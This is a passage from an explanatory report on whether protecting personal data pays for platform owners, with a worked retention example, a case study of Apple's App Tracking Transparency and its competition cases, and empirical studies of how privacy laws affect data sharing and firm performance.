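*Digital Privacy* (Thomas, 2026), a set of slides for a US Federal Trade Commission conference, describes lost advertising revenue as a transfer rather than a cost to society. That distinction matters to a regulator, but the platform owner still loses the money.

How much a platform owner loses by protecting personal data depends on how it makes money. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) model two competing firms in *Which Privacy Policy Works, Opt-In Requirement or Inference Regulation?* and conclude that privacy rules can help companies that earn money when people use a service, such as ride-hailing platforms, and hurt those that depend on user data. By the same reasoning, protection should cost Apple, which mainly sells devices, less than it costs Meta or Google.

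### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose a user yields $20 a year and 90% of users stay from each year to the next. The owner discounts future income at 8% a year, so $1.08 next year is worth $1 today. The first year's income is worth $20, the second year's is worth 20 × 0.90/1.08, and each later year's shrinks by the same fraction. Together they come to

20 × 1.08 / (1.08 − 0.90) = $120

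Now suppose protection costs $3 per user per year and raises the share who stay to 92%. The user is then worth

17 × 1.08 / (1.08 − 0.92) = $114.75

The owner has lost $5.25. To break even, it would have to retain 92.7% of users, which means keeping 27 of every 100 who would otherwise have left that year.

Breaches change the result. Suppose an unprotected owner runs a 2% risk each year of a breach or lawsuit that costs it $50 per user, and protection removes that risk. The expected loss is $1 a year, so the unprotected user yields $19 and is worth $114. Protection now pays, by 75 cents. Small changes in the assumptions can reverse this:

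| Assumptions | Value without protection | Value with protection | Does it pay? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No breach risk | $120.00 | $114.75 | No |
| 2% yearly risk of losing $50, which protection removes | $114.00 | $114.75 | Yes |
| The same, but protection removes only half the risk | $114.00 | $111.38 | No |
| The same as row two, but the owner also loses $2 a year in advertising | $114.00 | $101.25 | No |
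| The same as row two, but users share more, which earns $1 a year | $114.00 | $121.50 | Yes |

A loss of $50 per user is large, amounting to $5 billion for a service with 100 million users. If the $20 were the company's entire turnover per user, the maximum GDPR fine of 4% would be 80 cents per user. At a 2% risk, protection pays only if the loss exceeds $43.75 per user, so fines alone would not justify it here. The breach would also have to bring expensive lawsuits or drive many users away. An extra dollar a year from more sharing or new features is worth slightly more to the owner than removing the whole breach risk.

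### Why managers may not wait

In this example, protection pays off late, if at all. With the breach risk included, the protected user brings in less than the unprotected one in each of the first six years. At a discount rate of 8%, the protected user's discounted total does not overtake the unprotected user's until the 27th year. At rates above 9%, it never does.

Managers can also measure the gains from using data sooner than the losses. *When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents* (Xie, 2026) contrasts two field experiments on pricing. In one, personalised prices raised expected profit by 19% over the best single price. The other followed customers who had recently paid more for an item that the seller later discounted. Those who saw deeper discounts placed 14.8% fewer orders over the next 28 months. The experiments covered different markets, so we cannot simply subtract one result from the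 other, but a manager judged on this year's profit would see most of the first effect and little of the second.

### Promises that users cannot check

In the example, users stay because of the protection, so they have to know about it, but most know very little. King and colleagues found that all six American developers they studied spread their rules on chat data over several documents. About 60% of the people in Zou's survey did not know whether their assistant trained on their conversations. *Beyond PII* (2025) cites an earlier study in which few people used chatbots' privacy controls, and many misunderstood what happens when they opt out of training or delete data. A company that merely promises protection may therefore get as much credit from users as one that spends $3 per user on it.

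Some people choose an assistant for its privacy promises. Several interviewees in *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026), a study of chatbots as mental health support, preferred Claude to ChatGPT because of the privacy protections Anthropic stated at the time. But a company can change its terms after people have relied on them, as Anthropic did with its rule on training on user data.

*Beyond Provenance* (2026) models an AI memory platform that gains by promising to pay people for their data. Once it has the data, it gains nothing more by paying, so it breaks the promise. Economists call this a commitment problem. Users who expect the platform to break its promise supply distorted information. The platform could prevent this by binding itself to a rule in advance, but that is worthwhile only if enough users are wary. Trusting users supply accurate data without such a rule, so a platform with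 many of them earns more by staying opaque. It also has a reason to keep them uninformed and to make their data hard to move to a competitor.

A company can also weaken its protection gradually. *Dynamic Privacy Choices* (2022) models a platform that starts with strong privacy to encourage use and then reduces it. By then the platform has so much data about its users that they lose little by revealing a bit more, so they keep using it. An AI assistant with years of someone's history would be in the same position.

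### Users who cannot leave

Protection earns nothing through loyalty if users would have stayed anyway. If 98% of users in the worked example without breaches stayed each year because moving their history, files and settings was too much trouble, protection would have to raise that share to 99.5% to cover its cost. Zou notes that each assistant builds up such material as people use it, which makes switching harder.

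Martin argues in *Platforms Privacy and the Honeypot Problem* that dominant platforms can abuse their market power through their data policies, collecting and sharing data in ways that benefit the owner and harm the people on the platform. A model in *Privacy and Platform Competition* (2019) predicts that platforms will collect too much data for advertising when competition is weak. More competition would help with this problem, but not with the one discussed next.

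### One person's data reveals another's

The woman with the hepatitis C result can choose an assistant that protects her data, but her sister may paste their conversation into one that doesn't. Economists call such an effect on someone outside the decision an externality. *Too Much Data* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2022) shows how this externality lowers the price of personal data for everyone.

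The paper's example has two people and a platform that would pay up to $1 for what it can learn about each. Say the sister values her privacy at 50 cents and the woman values hers at $3 (the paper doesn't specify the second figure). Their data is so closely related that either person's data reveals nearly everything about both.

1. The sister sells, because the platform will pay more than her privacy is worth to her.
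2. The platform now knows almost everything about the woman too. She has little left to protect, so she will sell her own data for almost nothing.
3. Her data in turn reveals the sister's, so the sister cannot get a good price either.

The platform obtains both women's data for almost nothing. It gains $2, while they lose privacy they value at $3.50. Anyone who looked only at the price would conclude that neither woman cared about privacy.

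Real platforms have exposed people in this way on a large scale. VoxEU's *Can we have too much data*, a shorter account by the same economists, reports that about 270,000 Facebook users installed a personality app, which the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica used to infer detailed information about more than 50 million people, or about 185 for each installation.

This means people may pay a platform owner little for protection even if they value privacy highly, because other services will expose them anyway. Acemoglu and colleagues find that competition between platforms does not correct this and can make it worse. However, other people's data can also help a consumer. *The Economics of Social Data* (2020) defines the externality as a consumer's welfare when others share their data minus that consumer's welfare when they do not, and finds that it can be positive if the consumer learns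 something from the others. An assistant that has learned from many patients' questions might give the woman better advice.

### From a promise to a commitment

Attestation and audits address the commitment problem by making a broken promise visible. Suppose an owner could earn an extra $3 per user by secretly reading messages. If it has only promised not to, it can change a setting and keep the money. If a public log would reveal the change, the owner risks losing the users who came for the protection. By choosing to take on that risk, the owner gives people a reason to believe its promise.

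Attestation and auditing check different things. Attestation covers only a server's software, so someone has to assess the machine's surroundings separately, as Allen and colleagues point out. An auditor can do that, but only for a particular period. Xie makes a similar distinction about software agents that negotiate prices. Proof that an agent followed its rule does not show that it used the right information, and each kind of proof reduces suspicion only about what it covers.

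Companies may still buy too little verification. An owner that pays for an audit saves its users and business customers from having to investigate for themselves, but it cannot charge all of them for that benefit. In Xie's model, sellers provide too little verification for this reason.

A credible privacy guarantee can still be weak. *How Good Are Privacy Guarantees?* (Acemoglu, Fallah and colleagues, 2023) models a platform that always keeps its word but chooses how much protection to offer. Users benefit when the platform pools their data, for example to learn how common a disease is, and they lose when it learns about them individually. The more they value the pooled result, the less protection the platform needs to offer to get them to share. Under some conditions, it cuts protection so far that users end up worse off than if they had valued the result less. The owner of an AI assistant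 that improves by learning from all its users would have the same opportunity to offer less protection.

### Whether ordinary users notice

In *You do understand that people don't trust technology?*, McCall, Carreira and colleagues (2026) surveyed 966 Americans in 2024 and found that only about 7% were familiar with trusted execution environments, the technology behind these guarantees. The researchers described a medical study or a smart home device that protected its data in this way, then tested different explanations of the protection. Plain explanations that named a specific threat improved understanding, but hardly changed people's willingness to take part or buy. In each scenario in the first of the two surveys, between 20% and 22% of respondents were definitely willing. Everyone in that survey read about a protected product, so the result does not measure the effect of protection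 itself. An earlier study that McCall and colleagues cite found that people who understood the technology were more comfortable sharing data.

People seem more reluctant to share data with an AI system when they don't know how likely a leak is. Erlei, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff*, offered 610 participants a standard basket of products worth 20 coins, or one worth 35 coins if they gave an AI system their personal data. If the data leaked, a seller's algorithm would later charge them 30 coins more. When participants knew that the risk of a leak was 30%, about half chose the AI, as did about half of a comparison group that faced the same odds of a random surcharge but no leak. When participants knew only that the risk was between 10% and 50%, 34% or 42% chose the AI, depending on the kind of data, compared with 56% of the comparison group. A platform owner that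 can tell people how likely a leak is might therefore gain users.

The participants could also bid for a label that ruled out a leak in a second round. Those who had used the AI bid 17.7 coins on average, although the label could save them at most 15. Erlei and colleagues interpret this as strong demand for verified privacy. But the comparison group, who were bidding only to avoid a surcharge, offered about as much, so people may have been paying for certainty in general. The stakes were also small, as 50 coins were worth a dollar.

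Zou asked people to choose between imaginary subscription plans and calculated what each feature was worth to them. Keeping human reviewers out of their chats was worth $11.20 a month, avoiding sponsored answers $6.46, and keeping chats out of training $2.97. The first figure comes to $134 a year, which would easily cover the $3 in the worked example. But choices between imaginary plans are weak evidence, and only 18% of the participants had ever paid for a plan with better privacy. The ranking is more useful than the amounts, and suggests that an owner would do better to advertise that no employee can read a chat than to explain how its servers work.

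Ordinary users may not have to check anything themselves if others act for them, as Signal's developers did when they blocked Recall. A business that forbids an assistant after a bad audit does the same for its staff.

### The case for the data-hungry rival

The strongest commercial argument against protection is that a rival with more data builds a better product. Its better answers attract more users, who supply more data, and a company that protects personal data falls behind however trustworthy it is.

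*The Regulatory Trade-Off* (Sellitto, 2026) models two free platforms that differ in how much data, *d*, they combine across their services. Each unit of data improves the service by α for every user and harms a privacy-conscious user by δ, so that user's net gain is (α − δ)*d*. If α is larger than δ, even privacy-conscious users benefit more from the platform with more data. That platform also earns more from each user, because advertisers pay more for better targeting. In this model, rules that limit how platforms combine data help society only when the harm to privacy is large compared with the gains in quality and advertising.

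However, a company can often provide the better service without reading the data. In the same model, some people opt out of personalised advertising and still get the full quality of the service, and making it easier to opt out reliably increases welfare. Similarly, with sealed servers, the woman gets her summary but the company cannot use her messages for advertising. Much of what makes an assistant useful to her comes from her own messages and history, which a protected system can also use.

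This reply is weaker for improvements that come from studying everyone's conversations. Differential privacy allows some of this learning, but the model loses rare information, as VaultGemma did. A careful owner can also buy a better model from someone else, as Apple did from Google, reportedly for about $1 billion a year. If a billion people used Apple's AI features, that would be $1 per user per year, well below the $3 in the worked example. But the owner would then depend on a competitor that learns from its own users' chats and could raise the price.

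## Apple's App Tracking Transparency: what a platform owner gained and lost by withholding data

In April 2021, Apple began requiring iPhone apps to ask people's permission before tracking them across other companies' apps and websites. This policy, App Tracking Transparency, concerns advertising and started before AI assistants were common. But it is a much-studied case of a platform owner using technology to restrict the use of personal data. Researchers have had five years to measure the results, so it is easier to test whether protection pays in this case than with AI assistants. One important difference is that App Tracking Transparency mainly restricts other companies, while Apple's AI servers restrict Apple itself.

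### How the iPhone withholds the identifier

Every iPhone has an advertising identifier, a random number that apps could once read by default. If the woman with the hepatitis C result had installed a medication-tracking app in 2020, the app could have sent this number to an advertising company. When she later opened a game that worked with the same company, it would have received the number again, recognised her phone and perhaps shown her an advertisement for a liver clinic. A data broker could also have bought the record.

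Advertisers also used the identifier to measure results. *Evaluating The Impact of Privacy Regulation on E-Commerce Firms* (Aridor, Che and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of someone who clicks on a shoe advertisement on Facebook and buys the shoes in the maker's app. The app would report the purchase and the identifier to Meta, so Meta knew that the advertisement had worked.

Since iOS 14.5, an app that requests the iPhone's advertising identifier gets only zeros unless the user has agreed to tracking in a standard prompt. Users can also stop all apps from asking. If someone refuses, Apple's rules forbid the app from tracking them by other means, but the phone cannot enforce most of this, so Apple has to police it.

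Apple offers advertisers delayed reports instead, through SKAdNetwork and its successor, AdAttributionKit. When someone installs an app after seeing an advertisement for it, the phone itself reports the installation to the advertising company. In an early version, the phone waited at least a day, plus a random delay of up to another day, which made it hard to match a report to a person by its timing. The report included the campaign's number and a value from 0 to 63, which the app's maker could use to record an event such as a purchase. Apple left the value out if too few people had installed the app through that campaign. By adding up the reports, an advertiser could learn that a campaign had led to 400 installations and 30 purchases, but not who had made them.

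Apple may learn more than advertisers. *Goodbye Tracking?* (Kollnig, Shuba and colleagues, 2022) points out that Apple can see through the system which advertisements people clicked on. When one of the researchers asked, Apple did not deny that it might use this data for its own advertising, but said it would target only groups of at least 5,000 people with similar interests.

### How apps tried to get round it

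Kollnig and colleagues compared 1,685 apps from the British App Store with their updated versions, running each for 30 seconds and recording what it sent. Of the older versions, 26% sent the advertising identifier, and none of the newer ones did. The researchers had set the phone with the newer versions to refuse tracking, so the result confirms that the block works when a user says no. But the newer versions still contained about as many tracking libraries, code supplied by advertising and analytics companies, as the older ones.

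This code can sometimes recognise a phone without the identifier, by combining details such as its model, language, mobile carrier and software version until few other phones match. Apple forbids this technique, which is called fingerprinting. Nine of the apps obtained a shared identifier based on fingerprinting from servers run by Umeng, a subsidiary of the Chinese company Alibaba. The researchers reported this to Apple in November 2021. When they checked again eleven weeks later, some apps were still fetching the identifier, and others had begun to exchange data with Umeng under extra encryption, so the researchers could not see what it contained. The problem did not appear in a small test on the next version of the operating system, so Apple may have fixed it there.

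App makers can also ask people for data that lets advertising companies track them across apps. If someone gives two apps the same email address, an advertising company that receives it from both can link the two records. Kesler studied more than 580,000 iPhone apps in *The Impact of Apple's App Tracking Transparency on App Monetization*, and PPC Land describes an expanded version from July 2026. Among the apps still available in 2025, the share declaring that they collected data tied to an identified user rose from 10.4% to 24.1%. Much of this increase may be better reporting, because most apps had not yet filled in Apple's privacy labels in 2021. However, newer apps also declare such data more often than older ones, and the difference comes mainly from contact details such as names and email addresses.

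Apple relies on app makers to fill in those labels honestly, and many do not. Kesler, Skiera and colleagues (2025), in *Existence, Antecedents and Consequences of Non-Compliance in Mobile App Markets*, compared the labels of 852 apps with records from a large advertising firm. About 40% of the apps passed on the device's advertising identifier although their label denied it. False labels were less common on iPhones than on Android phones. A user may have agreed to tracking in an app with a false label, so the finding does not mean that the tracking prompt failed. On Apple's platform, the apps with false labels earned about 10% more advertising revenue than they would have without passing on the identifier.

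### Who bore the cost

*Did Apple's App Tracking Transparency Framework Harm the App Ecosystem?* (Cheyre, Leyden and colleagues, 2024) reports that people could turn the identifier off before 2021, but few did. Once apps had to ask permission, most people refused. PPC Land reports that 11% to 15% of people agreed soon after the launch, and cites an industry average of 38% in early 2026 from the measurement company Adjust. The two figures may come from different kinds of apps and different ways of counting, so they are weak evidence that people have become more willing to be tracked. Kraft and colleagues estimate that the share of American users whom advertisers could track fell from 72.6% to 17.9%.

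Meta, which had campaigned against the policy, expected it to reduce advertising revenue by about $10 billion in 2022, or roughly a twelfth of its total 2021 revenue. That estimate is rough and comes from an interested party, but Aridor and colleagues recount an experiment inside Meta that gives some support for a large effect. The median cost of winning a customer rose by 37% when Meta chose whom to show advertisements to without using data from other companies' apps and websites. Meta replaced some of the missing purchase records with statistical estimates. Its revenue fell slightly in 2022 and grew again in 2023.

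Small online shops seem to have suffered more. Aridor and colleagues used one set of records covering 1,801 shopping sites and another covering 2,442 advertisers. The share of people who clicked on Meta advertisements aimed at likely buyers, which depended on data from outside Meta, fell by 37% relative to advertisements aimed only at getting clicks. Advertisers moved some of their money to Google, but this did not make up for the loss. In the 2025 version of the study, shops that had relied heavily on Meta lost between 8% and 40% of their revenue relative to shops that had relied on it less, depending on the method. Small firms lost the most, and most of the missing orders would have come from new customers. Competitors may have won some of those customers, so the loss to online shopping as a whole was probably smaller.

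*Digital Advertising and Market Structure* (Deisenroth, Manjeer and colleagues, 2024) found a similar pattern across industries. Industries more exposed to the policy ended up with less advertising, fewer business establishments and higher prices. The study depends on Meta's private advertising data, which makes it harder for outsiders to check.

Critics had also predicted that free apps would disappear or start charging. App makers told Britain's competition authority that they had lost 25% to 30% or more of their revenue, but few seem to have stopped making apps. In a June 2026 revision of their paper, Cheyre and colleagues compare all the apps on Apple's store with those on Google's, which the policy did not affect. They found that fewer new iPhone apps appeared at first, but the number of apps then recovered. Developers used slightly less advertising code and slightly more payment code.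 Kesler, who also used Google's store as a comparison, found that the policy raised the share of iPhone apps with an upfront price by only 0.071 percentage points.

Comparisons between the two stores can miss part of the effect, because a developer with apps in both may change its apps in both. Kesler therefore excluded such developers from the main estimate and still found only a tiny effect. These findings are consistent with the reported losses, since an app can earn less and stay in the store.

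The effects on consumers were mixed. Cheyre and colleagues found no meaningful change in apps' average ratings or number of reviews, which suggests that people did not get noticeably worse apps. Kesler examined hundreds of thousands of reviews and found little sign that people complained more about advertisements. Cheyre and colleagues also cite a study by Bian and colleagues in which financial fraud fell after the policy in regions where more people had iPhones. Bian and colleagues attribute the fall to reduced tracking. If they are right, people gained a benefit that they could not have seen in any app. However, consumers also faced the higher prices that Deisenroth and colleagues found.

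All these estimates come from a period when advertisers could still track many people on other devices. *Privacy Interventions and Publishers’ Revenues* (2026) criticises earlier research for overlooking how the industry adapts. When only iPhone users are hard to track, advertisers can move their money to Android users, so iPhone apps may lose more than they would if nobody could be tracked.

### What Apple gained

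Apple sells advertisements in App Store search results and chooses them with its own data, so it does not need the identifier that it withholds from others. Kollnig and colleagues refer to press reports that Apple's share of the market had tripled soon after the policy began. Apple then paid for a study that reached the opposite conclusion, judging by the title of MacRumors' *Apple-Commissioned Report Says App Tracking Transparency Hasn't Significantly Benefitted Company* (2022). Neither is strong evidence, because Apple might have gained some of that share anyway and had an obvious interest in the study's result. The research on advertisers shows that they moved money away from Meta, but Aridor and colleagues identify Google as the recipient.

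Commentators have suggested that Apple also had a financial motive. It often takes a commission when people pay for an app or for something inside it, but it generally gets no share of an app's advertising revenue, so it would earn more if the policy pushed apps from advertising to payments. Kesler's results suggest that this was not a large source of income, because few apps switched. Apple could still have gained if apps that already charged started to charge more people.

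Apple told the German competition authority that the policy helps position it as a company that protects data well. This is plausible, and German data protection authorities also view the policy favourably. Its effect on iPhone sales is much harder to establish, and any claim that it raised sales is an inference. Apple added the prompt to existing iPhones in a free update, so people did not need to buy a new phone to get it, and there was no comparable group of up-to-date iPhones without it.

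Apple also gave up little under the policy, because it barely restricted Apple's own use of data. In *Poor Privacy Practices Of The Apple App Store*, Leith (2026) recorded what the store on an old iPhone in Ireland sent to Apple. Searches for a diabetes app and a skin cancer app each brought up a related advertisement as the first result. The store also reported searches, taps, and the apps and advertisements viewed, with identifiers that linked them to the user and the phone. Leith found no way to opt out. The store did not need these reports to find and install apps, because it kept working when Leith blocked them.

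The reports are more worrying than the advertisements. Apple can match an advertisement to the current search without knowing anything else about the person. Breuer, Becker and Hollick (2026), in *Ad Personalization and Transparency in Mobile Ecosystems*, gave test accounts different characteristics and interests and detected only rare cases of targeted advertising in Apple's and Google's stores. But if the woman searched for a hepatitis app, Apple would have a record of the search under her account, and only Apple's policies would limit what it did with that record.

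App Tracking Transparency is weak evidence that a company profits by restricting itself, because Meta, small shops and app makers bore most of the measured cost, while Apple could claim credit for protecting people.

### The competition cases

Competition authorities accuse Apple of holding other companies to stricter rules than itself. These are the main cases so far:

| Place | Date | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
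| France | March 2025 | Fine of €150 million |
| Italy | December 2025 | Fine of €98.6 million |
| Germany | August 2026 | Binding commitments for seven years, with no fine |
| United Kingdom | September 2026 | A class action for $2.7 billion, not yet decided |

Romania and Poland have their own proceedings. The two fines together are less than Apple's revenue for one day, so they hardly affect whether the policy was worthwhile. The British claim is more than eight times as large as the two combined. According to AppleInsider's *Apple sued over App Tracking Transparency in $2.7 billion class action* (2026), a former British antitrust director brought the claim, alleging that Apple designed the policy to disadvantage developers.

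Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, said in its preliminary view of February 2025 that Apple might be favouring its own services. According to PPC Land, the authority objected that the prompt for other companies' apps showed a warning hand and used the word "tracking", while Apple's prompt for its own advertising referred to "personalised" advertisements and steered people towards agreeing. It also objected that other companies often had to ask users twice, once under data protection law and once under Apple's rules, while Apple had to ask only once. The French and Italian authorities also objected to the double request.

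Apple replied that its rules comply with competition law and protect people more than data protection law requires. It defines tracking as combining data with other companies' data or sharing it with data brokers, so its own advertising, which uses data from Apple's services, does not count. The distinction has some merit, because data that stays with one company reaches fewer hands, but Kollnig and colleagues argue that it does not address the usual cause of privacy problems. A company with a phone, an app store, a payment service and a map can learn a lot about someone without buying any data.

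Apple nonetheless agreed to redesign the prompt. It will remove the hand and the word "tracking", and make the wording of the two prompts more similar. App makers will get up to 4,000 characters to explain why they want the data, where Apple now allows a sentence or two, and may combine the two requests into one. Apple has four months from receiving the decision to make these changes, until around mid-December 2026. An independent trustee will check that it complies.

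PPC Land reports that the changes apply only to users in Germany, but Belfiore (2026), in *En Europe, Apple va revoir son anti tracker pour iOS*, writes that they will extend to nearly all of the European Union.

The advertising industry and privacy advocates both found fault with the result. ZAW (2026), the German advertising association, which backed the complaint, thinks companies now have a substantial basis for claiming damages. That may be optimistic, because the authority closed the case without finding that Apple had broken the law. *Kartellamt verpflichtet Apple zu manipulativem Design* (Reuter, 2026), a comment piece on a German digital rights site, argues that the authority has weakened a warning that worked. A 4,000-character sales pitch may well be harder to refuse than one sentence, although the authority insists that its aim is free choice, not a higher rate of consent.

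Andreas Mundt, head of the Bundeskartellamt, said that Apple may protect its users more strictly than the law requires, as long as it does not treat its own services better than those of competitors. A platform owner can meet that condition by accepting the same limits, but then it loses some of its own income from data.

### The rule on sharing data with AI services

In November 2025, Apple extended its privacy rules for app makers to AI. Its App Store guidelines already required apps to get permission before sharing personal data. They now also require an app to clearly disclose where it will share personal data with third parties, "including with third-party AI", and to get explicit permission first. If the woman's medication app sends her notes to an outside language model for a summary, it has to tell her and get her permission first. Apple can reject or remove an app that breaks the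 guidelines.

The rule addresses a real gap, because many apps use another company's AI model and people may not realise that this company receives what they type. The rule may also help Apple by giving developers a reason to choose its model over a competitor's. An app that uses the language model built into the iPhone does not need this permission, because it does not send the text to anyone. Competition authorities could raise the same charge again if Apple set looser requirements for its own AI features. Apple did begin showing its own permission request in July 2026, when some of its apps started sending data to Google.

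Enforcing the rule will be harder than withholding the advertising identifier. The phone can replace an identifier with zeros, but the app already has the woman's notes and needs them to work. Apple's reviewers can see whether the app contacts an AI company directly from the phone, but not whether the app's own server forwards the notes to one. Umeng's servers posed the same difficulty because they calculated an identifier out of Apple's reach.

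Apple's experience with other declarations is discouraging. *AVP-Inspect* (2026) examined apps for Apple's Vision Pro headset, 84 of which included a privacy declaration in a standard format that software can check. Of these, 23 declared no tracking but sent personal data to known tracking companies' servers. Some of those companies also supply ordinary usage statistics, which Apple does not count as tracking, so some of the 23 apps may not have broken its rules. But Apple could have spotted the mismatch by running the apps and watching where they sent data. That test would not, however, show what an app maker's server forwards to an AI company.

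## Measured effects of stronger privacy on data sharing, share prices and user loyalty

App Tracking Transparency mainly restricted companies other than Apple. Researchers have also studied companies that have to protect data themselves, measuring whether people share more data, stay longer or value the company more highly. They mostly measured these effects after a new law, a company announcement or a breach, so most of the evidence concerns laws and policies rather than engineering such as sealed servers.

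### Shopping receipts in California and Virginia

Some of the best evidence that privacy makes people share more data comes from an American app that gives users points towards gift cards for uploading their shopping receipts. Brands pay the app to promote products and to learn what people buy. On 1 January 2023, new laws in California and Virginia gave people more control over such data, including the right to stop companies from selling it. *In Privacy We Trust* (Demirci, Israeli and Ascarza, 2025) examined whether the app's users in those two states then uploaded more or fewer receipts.

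The researchers followed 15,806 people who had started using the app in the first week of October 2022. They compared users in the two states with users elsewhere, because uploads could also change after January for reasons unrelated to the laws. People shop differently at Christmas, and new users often lose interest. In an invented example, weekly uploads fall from 5.0 to 4.6 in the two states and from 5.0 to 4.2 elsewhere. Without the laws, uploads in the two states would probably have fallen to 4.2 as well, so the laws added 0.4 uploads a week.

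This reasoning works only if uploads in both groups followed the same trend before the laws, and they did not. In the first weeks, users in California and Virginia uploaded noticeably more than the others. The researchers corrected for this by giving more weight to users elsewhere whose uploads had followed a similar pattern up to January. They used this weighted group to estimate how much users in California and Virginia would have uploaded without the new laws.

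Compared with that group, people in the two states uploaded 9.2% more receipts after the laws took effect, or about 0.38 more per person per week. A second method, which matched people on their characteristics and earlier behaviour, gave an increase of 5.4%. People in the two states also shared receipts from a wider range of shops. Receipts from health-related shops rose by only 1.7%, compared with 6.5% for department stores. The app had not raised its rewards in the two states, and people there had not started spending more, so neither explains the increase.

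The increase was largest among people who had shared least. The less active half uploaded about 7% more and the more active half only 0.6% more, as one would expect if the laws reassured people who had been holding back. But these increases come to about 0.06 receipts a week in the less active half and 0.04 in the more active half, while the estimate for everyone is 0.38. Demirci and colleagues warn against comparing the two halves directly, because each has its own comparison group. Even so, the overall average should lie between the averages for the two halves, so the size of the effect seems to depend heavily on the choice of comparison group.

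The Consumer Expenditure Survey, a government survey of American households' spending, supports the direction of the result. The new laws do not apply to it. After January 2023, the share of questions that people in California and Virginia answered rose by 1.45 percentage points, from about 96%, relative to people in other states. The rise was again largest among people who had previously answered the fewest questions. The share who raised a privacy concern during the interview fell by 5 percentage points, from about 14%. People seem to have felt safer sharing data in general, even where the laws gave them no new protection.

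### How far the receipt study reaches

Demirci and colleagues used the same household survey to look for an effect of California's earlier privacy law, which took effect in 2020, and found none. They argue that the 2023 law was considerably stronger, and the pandemic may have hidden a small effect in 2020. But the earlier law also gave Californians important rights over their data, so such rights do not reliably make people more willing to share it.

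The app also added privacy controls around when the 2023 laws took effect, including ways to see and delete one's data. Users in every state saw the new screens, so the screens cannot explain the whole difference between states. However, Californians also got their own pages about their rights and an easier way to opt out, and the study cannot separate the effect of the law from the effect of those pages. This matters to platform owners because they can add such pages without waiting for a law.

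The laws did not change who was technically able to read the receipts. They let people opt out of the sale of their data, but the app could still collect it. A receipt is also worth less to the app if the person who uploaded it has opted out, so a 9.2% increase in receipts may not raise income by as much.

The app could also get the same effect by paying users slightly more. Demirci and colleagues estimate that raising the average reward by half a cent per offer would bring in one more receipt per person per week. Matching the effect of the laws would take only about a fifth of a cent per offer. If someone took up ten offers a week (an invented figure), this would cost the app about $1 a year, compared with $3 per user per year for protection in the earlier worked example. An owner who only wanted more receipts would therefore spend less by offering slightly larger gift cards than by building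 that protection.

Rewards may work less well for more sensitive data. A small payment might persuade someone to photograph a supermarket receipt, but it probably wouldn't persuade the woman with the hepatitis C result to tell an assistant about it. If protection would persuade her, it is worth much more to the owner than the receipt data indicate. The small increase for health-related shops casts doubt on this, although the app's users had no new technical protection for those receipts. The study covers only nine weeks after the laws took effect, so it cannot show whether people keep sharing more.

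### Early losses and later gains from privacy laws

*Privacy trade-offs in international markets* (Chisam, Moffett and colleagues, 2026) found that privacy regulations led to financial setbacks for companies in the short term and gains in the long term, which it attributes to customers' trust. The paper covers ten regulations across 24 countries and uses an event study, which compares how companies performed around an event with how they would have been expected to perform without it.

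Early losses were larger under strict regulations and for companies that relied heavily on data or had few resources. In countries with effective institutions, where companies face real pressure to comply, early losses were smaller and later gains larger. Meta and Google both depend on data, which would suggest larger early losses, but they also have ample money to adapt, which would suggest smaller ones. In *Turn Privacy Regulation into a Competitive Advantage*, a summary for managers, Chisam, Moffett and colleagues (2026) add that a company can reuse what it builds for one privacy law to comply with the next.

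The later gains are harder to attribute to privacy than the early losses. If a company's share price falls on the day a government announces a privacy law, the law probably caused the fall. Years later, new products, changes of management and a pandemic may also have affected the price. An earlier study by the same lead author, *Understanding the Impacts of Data Privacy Regulation on Firm Performance* (Chisam, 2023), tested two global samples and two from single countries, and the results suggested that privacy laws hurt companies overall. Rules that gave customers control did less harm, while rules that required transparency did more. The finding on transparency is in tension with the receipt study, which credits transparency with making people more willing to share data.

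Most studies of the European Union's GDPR, which took effect in May 2018, have found costs:

- **Profits.** Frey and Presidente (2024), in *Privacy regulation and firm performance*, compared companies that were more and less exposed to European markets. Technology companies' profits fell by 2.1%, but their sales did not fall. Customers apparently did not leave, but they did not reward the companies with enough extra business to cover the cost of complying either.
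- **Use of websites.** *The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on Online Usage* (2024) covers 6,286 websites in 24 industries. Over the 18 months after the law took effect, people used the average website less than they otherwise would have.
- **Share prices.** American companies exposed to the GDPR lost market value when it took effect, according to the University of East Anglia's account of research by Motoki and Pinto.
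- **Innovation.** Yoon, Belkhouja and Dau (2025), in *Privacy protection laws, national culture, and artificial intelligence innovation around the world*, found less AI innovation in the countries that the GDPR affected. Among drug and biotechnology companies, spending on research was about 39% lower four years after stricter privacy laws, according to *Privacy Regulation and R&D Investments*.

The last figure should most worry anyone who expects the costs to fade, because four years is long enough for a company to adapt. But drug companies need detailed patient records, and a law that makes those harder to get hampers their main activity. By contrast, a company whose assistant runs on sealed servers can still give each user the full service.

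Some companies have done well under the GDPR. *Regulation as opportunity* (Cao and Kretschmer, 2026) found that among large American lenders and payment networks, those that did more of their business in Europe, and so were more exposed to the law, increased their revenue and operating income more than the others. The study covered only a small group of very large companies, which may have grown in Europe for other reasons. *Impact of GDPR on data privacy and global digital trade*, from Thunderbird School of Global Management, describes a study in which foreign apps became more successful in the European Union after the GDPR. The researchers think the law reassured people about apps from companies they did not know. If so, the law helped companies that people had reason to doubt, and a famous platform might gain less.

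These results are an imperfect guide to what Apple or Meta would earn from sealed servers. A law also binds competitors, so complying with it gives a company little advantage over them. A company that builds protection voluntarily can stand out, but it bears a cost that its competitors avoid. The GDPR also brought consent requests to much of the web, which may have put some visitors off, whereas a sealed server protects data without interrupting users.

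### When companies choose privacy and advertise it

Two studies of voluntary privacy efforts disagree about whether they pay. One of them, *Customer Data Privacy Stewardship* (2026), reports that companies with strong, visible privacy practices perform better. Moffett, Chisam and colleagues (2026) summarize the same research in *Data Privacy Is a Growth Strategy*. They examined 360 announcements of new or improved privacy practices over 14 years and found that share prices tended to rise in response. Using data from the privacy software company Osano and the polling company YouGov, they also found 12.31% higher customer patronage for brands with strong privacy reputations. In experiments, strong privacy practices made people more willing to buy.

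The experiments are the best evidence that privacy itself has an effect, though they measured intentions rather than behavior. The comparison of brands is weaker evidence, because a company that handles data carefully may also make better products or treat its customers better. Announcements have a similar problem, because companies may time them to coincide with other good news.

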